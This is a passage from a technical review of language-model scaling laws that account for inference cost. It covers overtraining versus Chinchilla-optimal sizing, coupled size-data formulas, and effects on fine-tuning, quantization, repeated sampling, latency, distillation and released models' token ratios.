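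They say the sweep by Sardana and colleagues should separate the size and data terms well because it covers a wide range of tokens-per-parameter ratios. Their screening formula supports this for the full set of ratios from 10 to 10,000, with each ratio counted once. The ratios from 10 to 100 fail the test on their own. Some of the difference between the short-run fit and the full fit may therefore come from the short runs' inability to separate size from data, rather than from a weakness specific to long training.

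### A formula in which size and data interact

Better data cannot help if the formula has the wrong shape. In the Chinchilla law, the two penalties simply add up, so going from 1 to 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs and found that it does not hold. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects added up to. They propose

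L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. Their fits gave k = 0.41 on Farseer, an existing set of 404 runs, and k = 0.31 on 134 runs of their own. With k below 1, extra text helps a small model less than a large one. This could explain why Sardana and colleagues found no curve that suited both their smallest model and the others.

The new law predicted held-out runs more accurately. For training sets larger than any in the fit, the average error fell from 1.98 to 0.88 percent on Farseer and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent on the other set. In a separate test on the Farseer runs that used the most compute, at 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, it fell from 1.94 to 0.42 percent. These differences matter because a 2 percent error in loss can mean a threefold error in the amount of training text. But the interaction was weaker in DeepMind's original measurements, where Videau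 and colleagues found k much closer to 1 and no real advantage over the Chinchilla law.

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) provided independent support in November 2026 in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. They studied a modified architecture, but fitted one law to it and to ordinary models, with up to 1,600 training tokens per parameter, including repeated text. Simply adding the size and data penalties gave about three times the error of a coupled formula equivalent to Videau and colleagues'. In Huang and colleagues' fit, the larger penalty dominates, so whichever of size and data is scarcer limits the model. The law, fitted to models with 60 to 271 million parameters, predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3 percent.

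The method in "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" still works with this formula. Two models have the same loss under the coupled law exactly when the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the condition for the cheapest model changes only in its constants. The table applies each set of constants to a model half the training-optimal size and to the floor. The third column gives the demand at which the half-size model breaks even, as a multiple of the training-optimal model's training tokens.

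| Fit | Extra training compute at half size | Break-even demand | Smallest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's constants, as used by Sardana and colleagues | 21% | 1.2 times | 10% |
| Sardana and colleagues, all 47 runs | 13% | 0.8 times | 4% |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 26% | 1.6 times | 15% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 26% | 1.6 times | 15% |
| Huang and colleagues | 38% | 2.3 times | 22% |
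| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 90% | 5.4 times | 35% |

Even 5.4 times the training tokens is modest demand for a popular service, so halving the model would lower total cost under all of these fits. The floor on model size is the more serious constraint. In the paper's table of cost-optimal models, four of the five have less than 35 percent of their baseline's parameters. If the last fit held at that scale and those baselines were training-optimal, these four models could not reach the required loss with any amount of text.

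## Evidence from use: fine-tuning, repeated sampling, serving speed and released models

Sardana and colleagues treat two models with the same pretraining loss as equally useful, so only their costs differ. But developers rarely serve a model straight from pretraining. They train it further for particular tasks, store its parameters in fewer bits, and may let it attempt a problem several times. Under these conditions, small overtrained models can perform better or worse than larger models with the same pretraining loss.

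### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models pretrained for longer are still better after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the same data, using the learning rate (the size of the updates to the parameters) that worked best for that copy.

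Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training assistants, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent lower on school science questions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it was only about as good as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

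The decline began at more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. The models in Sardana and colleagues' cost table have about 320 to 1,400. Springer and colleagues found no decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so larger models may also decline at higher ratios.

All the OLMo-1B copies came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later copies differed in learning rate as well as in training text. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six datasets. Long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting ordinary web text with four of the datasets, and worse at the new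 task with two.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, nevertheless mainly blame the learning rate. They measured sharpness, which is how much a model's predictions change when random noise is added to its parameters. SmolLM3's developers trained the 3-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering the rate. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and climbed steeply once it fell. The amount the model forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, the damage should have built up over the first 3,000 tokens per parameter, while the rate was still constant.

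Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, and most of their models have 1 to 3 billion parameters. The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small runs and longer pretraining still did harm. But those runs lowered the rate gradually from start to finish, so the longer ones made many more updates at low rates.

Developers cannot skip lowering the learning rate, because it reduces the loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a remedy that trains the model to keep its loss low even when its parameters shift slightly. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and fine-tuned them on computer code. When both models had learned the code equally well, the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.5 in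 the conventionally trained model and by 0.1 in the model trained with the remedy. This advantage grew with the amount of pretraining.

The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each update, but using it only for a short phase at the end of training gives much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues applied it for 50 billion tokens to a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and this reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics.

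Among models of the same size and the same pretraining loss, the conventionally trained ones still forgot more. Size and pretraining loss therefore do not determine how good a model will be after fine-tuning. A developer choosing between a small overtrained model and a larger one should fine-tune both before deciding.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization means storing parameters in fewer bits so that chips can load them faster. The dollar version of Sardana and colleagues' calculation converts parameters to 8-bit integers and assumes that this costs no quality. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the loss in quality depends on how long the model was trained. They pretrained 465 models, with 30 to 220 million parameters for the main fits and up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter, and quantized them at several precisions. For models trained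 at 16 bits, the added loss followed

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where P is the number of bits and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Because a and b are similar, the damage grows roughly with tokens per parameter. Beyond some amount of training text, more text makes the quantized model worse even though it still improves the original.

The damage also falls exponentially with the number of bits, so an 8-bit conversion should do far less harm than a 3- or 4-bit one. Kumar and colleagues' result is therefore a bigger problem for services that compress models further than Sardana and colleagues assume.

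*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) checked the claim on open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The learning rate mattered here too. The error from quantizing SmolLM3 to 4 bits changed little while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell. In controlled runs with 160 million parameters, models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with similar quantization errors.

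Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate throughout training, the damage from quantization again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million. Averaging several saved copies of a model also reduced the damage. Overtrained models seem more fragile under common training methods, but a developer who plans to quantize can avoid much of the problem.

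### Several tries at the same cost

Small models have an advantage that Sardana and colleagues leave out, because their calculation gives every request a single answer. If a model is half as large, it can answer twice for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how this changes the best size. A model that answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent try has a probability of

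1 − (1 − p)^k

of being right at least once in k tries. They limited training compute to 6ND and inference compute to 2Nk per token, then looked for the best combination of size, training text and number of tries.

They used 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, 21 of which they had overtrained themselves, and eight simple tasks covering knowledge, reasoning and language. They fitted their formulas to the 85 models with more conventional ratios and predicted the results of the other 21 with an average relative error of 2.8 percent for one formula and 8.4 percent for the other. Under both formulas, the optimal model is far smaller and far more overtrained than under the Chinchilla law.

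The measured results agreed with the predictions. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded on 49.9 percent of the questions, compared with 27.3 percent for the training-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters. Both models used the same training compute, so the small one was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the large one on about 21. The inference budget of 2 billion FLOPs per token allowed the small model 27 tries and the large one about two.

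The number of tries may account for the entire gap. If all the questions were equally hard, the small model would reach its score by getting only 2.5 percent of its tries right, and the large model by getting 13.5 percent right. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true average accuracy per try is higher for both, but a user who wants one answer could easily be better off with the larger model.

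Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any of the answers is right. This makes sense for programs that can be tested or proofs that a computer can check. In an ordinary conversation, someone or something has to pick out the good answer, and the budget does not include that work. The models are also tiny, and several scores are close to zero. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model led by 0.14 percent to 0.07.

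Fine-tuning weakened the advantage of overtrained models but did not remove it. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 1.2 percent before fine-tuning and the training-optimal model scored 0.22 percent. After fine-tuning on the answers, they scored 66.8 and 57.6 percent. The recommended number of tokens per parameter also fell somewhat but remained well above the Chinchilla ratio. The drop fits Springer and colleagues' finding that overtrained models are harder to adapt.

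### Speed at the same size

Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to serving cost. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that models of the same size can differ by up to 3.5 times in latency, the time a user waits. One reason is that a chip has to compute a model's layers one after another, so a deep, narrow model responds more slowly than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters. A developer who halves the number of parameters but chooses a slow shape could end up with a slower model.

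Bian and colleagues also object that developers can hardly estimate a model's lifetime demand. This objection is less serious than the one about model shape, because in the worked example a forecast wrong by a factor of five required at most 16 percent more compute. The effect of shape is large enough to outweigh the savings that "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates, and a formula with N as its only measure of serving cost cannot account for it.

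### Shrinking a larger model instead

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a developer could train a large model and then shrink it. One way to shrink a model is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to each possible next token.

The earlier worked example shows how hard it is for distillation to save compute if the teacher has no other use. Overtraining the 7-billion-parameter model took only 0.7 × 10²² FLOPs more than training the 13-billion-parameter one. If a developer trains the larger model first to serve as the teacher, distillation must therefore use less than 0.7 × 10²² FLOPs to save compute overall. Each token takes 42 billion FLOPs for training the small model and 26 billion for running the teacher, so that compute is enough for about 100 billion tokens, while ordinary training needs 1.24 trillion.

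If the teacher already exists, the developer can distill on up to about 770 billion tokens with the compute that overtraining would use. Distillation is then the better choice if it cuts the required text by about 40 percent. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments. Ordinary training was generally better when the developer needed one small model and would have to train a teacher for it. Distillation was better, up to a certain amount of compute, when a teacher was available or could be used for several small models. Many companies release models in several sizes and train a large one anyway, so the objection is a good one for them.

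Quantization is a stronger reason to start with a larger model. A 13-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 6.5 gigabytes, while a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up 7. The two would be about equally fast in small batches, where speed depends on loading the parameters. According to Kumar and colleagues' law, the larger model would also lose less quality from 4-bit storage than the smaller, overtrained one. The advantage shrinks with large batches, because the larger model needs almost twice as much arithmetic.

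Kumar and colleagues found a related effect when the model is also trained in low precision. In their fit, doubling the parameters and halving the precision from 16 to 8 bits lowers the loss at the same training and serving cost. A developer who wants the cheapest model should therefore choose the number of bits together with the model size and the amount of training text.

### What developers release

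Meta's models show how quickly practice moved away from 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest LLaMA model of February 2023 had about 150. Llama 2 7B, released that July, had about 290, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 of 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900. (Roberts and colleagues describe Llama 2 7B as being at 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is the ratio itself, about 14 times the rule of thumb.)

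Other developers have made the same change as Meta. In an appendix to their November 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models whose developers published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. They treated mixture-of-experts models separately because these models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token.

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
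|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

Most of these models are well beyond the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest are past the point where Springer and colleagues saw fine-tuned models get worse.

The reverse calculation gave a demand of 1.4 trillion tokens for LLaMA-7B. For Llama 3 8B, it gives 88 trillion with DeepMind's constants. The table adds the result with the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, and two results from the dollar version that count only the cost of generating text. The last column shows how long DeepSeek's service would have taken to handle that many tokens at its early 2025 volume.

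| Calculation | Demand at which Llama 3 8B is the cheapest model of its quality | Time at DeepSeek's volume |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, DeepMind's constants | 88 trillion tokens served | 4 months |
| FLOPs, corrected constants | 190 trillion tokens served | 8 months |
| Dollars, 1% utilization | 4.8 trillion tokens generated | 1 month |
| Dollars, 10% utilization | 48 trillion tokens generated | 9 months |

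So a single popular service could reach any of these volumes within a year. By the paper's reasoning, 1,900 tokens per parameter is not excessive for a widely used model.

Meta may not have chosen the ratio this way. It published the model's parameters, so other companies and individuals pay for much of the use, and no one has a count of the total. It also trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens. For that model, the FLOP calculation with DeepMind's constants gives a demand of only 19 trillion tokens. Perhaps Meta expected the smaller model to get more use, or had one body of text and used it for both.

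The survey is consistent with the same two explanations. At the median ratios, models with 0.5, 4 and 30 billion parameters would have 3.4, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion training tokens. From the smallest model to the largest, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of about 30, while the amount of text less than doubles. Developers who train every size on roughly the same text would produce this pattern, but so would developers who follow the paper and expect similar demand for each size. Memory is another possible reason for building the smallest models, since a model meant for a phone has to fit on the phone however little its owner uses it.

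The paper's influence is equally hard to trace. Databricks credits the paper for DBRX, the model the company released in March 2024, but Meta had given serving cost as a reason for overtraining ten months before the paper's first version appeared. The survey also omits every model whose developer keeps its size or training data secret, including the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

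### Running out of new text

The formula in "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" assumes that new text never runs out. Huang and colleagues write that high-quality text now limits pretraining more than compute does, and that developers commonly go through their best sources several times. In their experiments, the loss kept falling through four passes at every model size. For a model with 134 million parameters, four passes over the same text were worth one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much new text.

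If Huang and colleagues' law holds for much larger models, a modest shortage of text is not a serious obstacle. For the largest model in Sardana and colleagues' cost table, about 7 trillion different tokens, each used four times, would work almost as well as 27 trillion new ones and take slightly more compute. But Huang and colleagues tested the law only on models with up to 778 million parameters, so this is a very large extrapolation.

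Their modified architecture is another way to put training compute into a model that still takes little compute to serve. It feeds the state of the model's top layer at each token into the input for the next one. Training then takes about 20 to 27 percent more compute per token, but generating a token takes almost the same amount as before. With 400 different tokens per parameter and a compute budget of two ordinary passes, the modified model needed 44 to 48 percent less training compute than a conventional model of the same size to reach the same loss. A somewhat larger conventional model trained with the same compute reached a lower loss, but it would need more compute for every token served.
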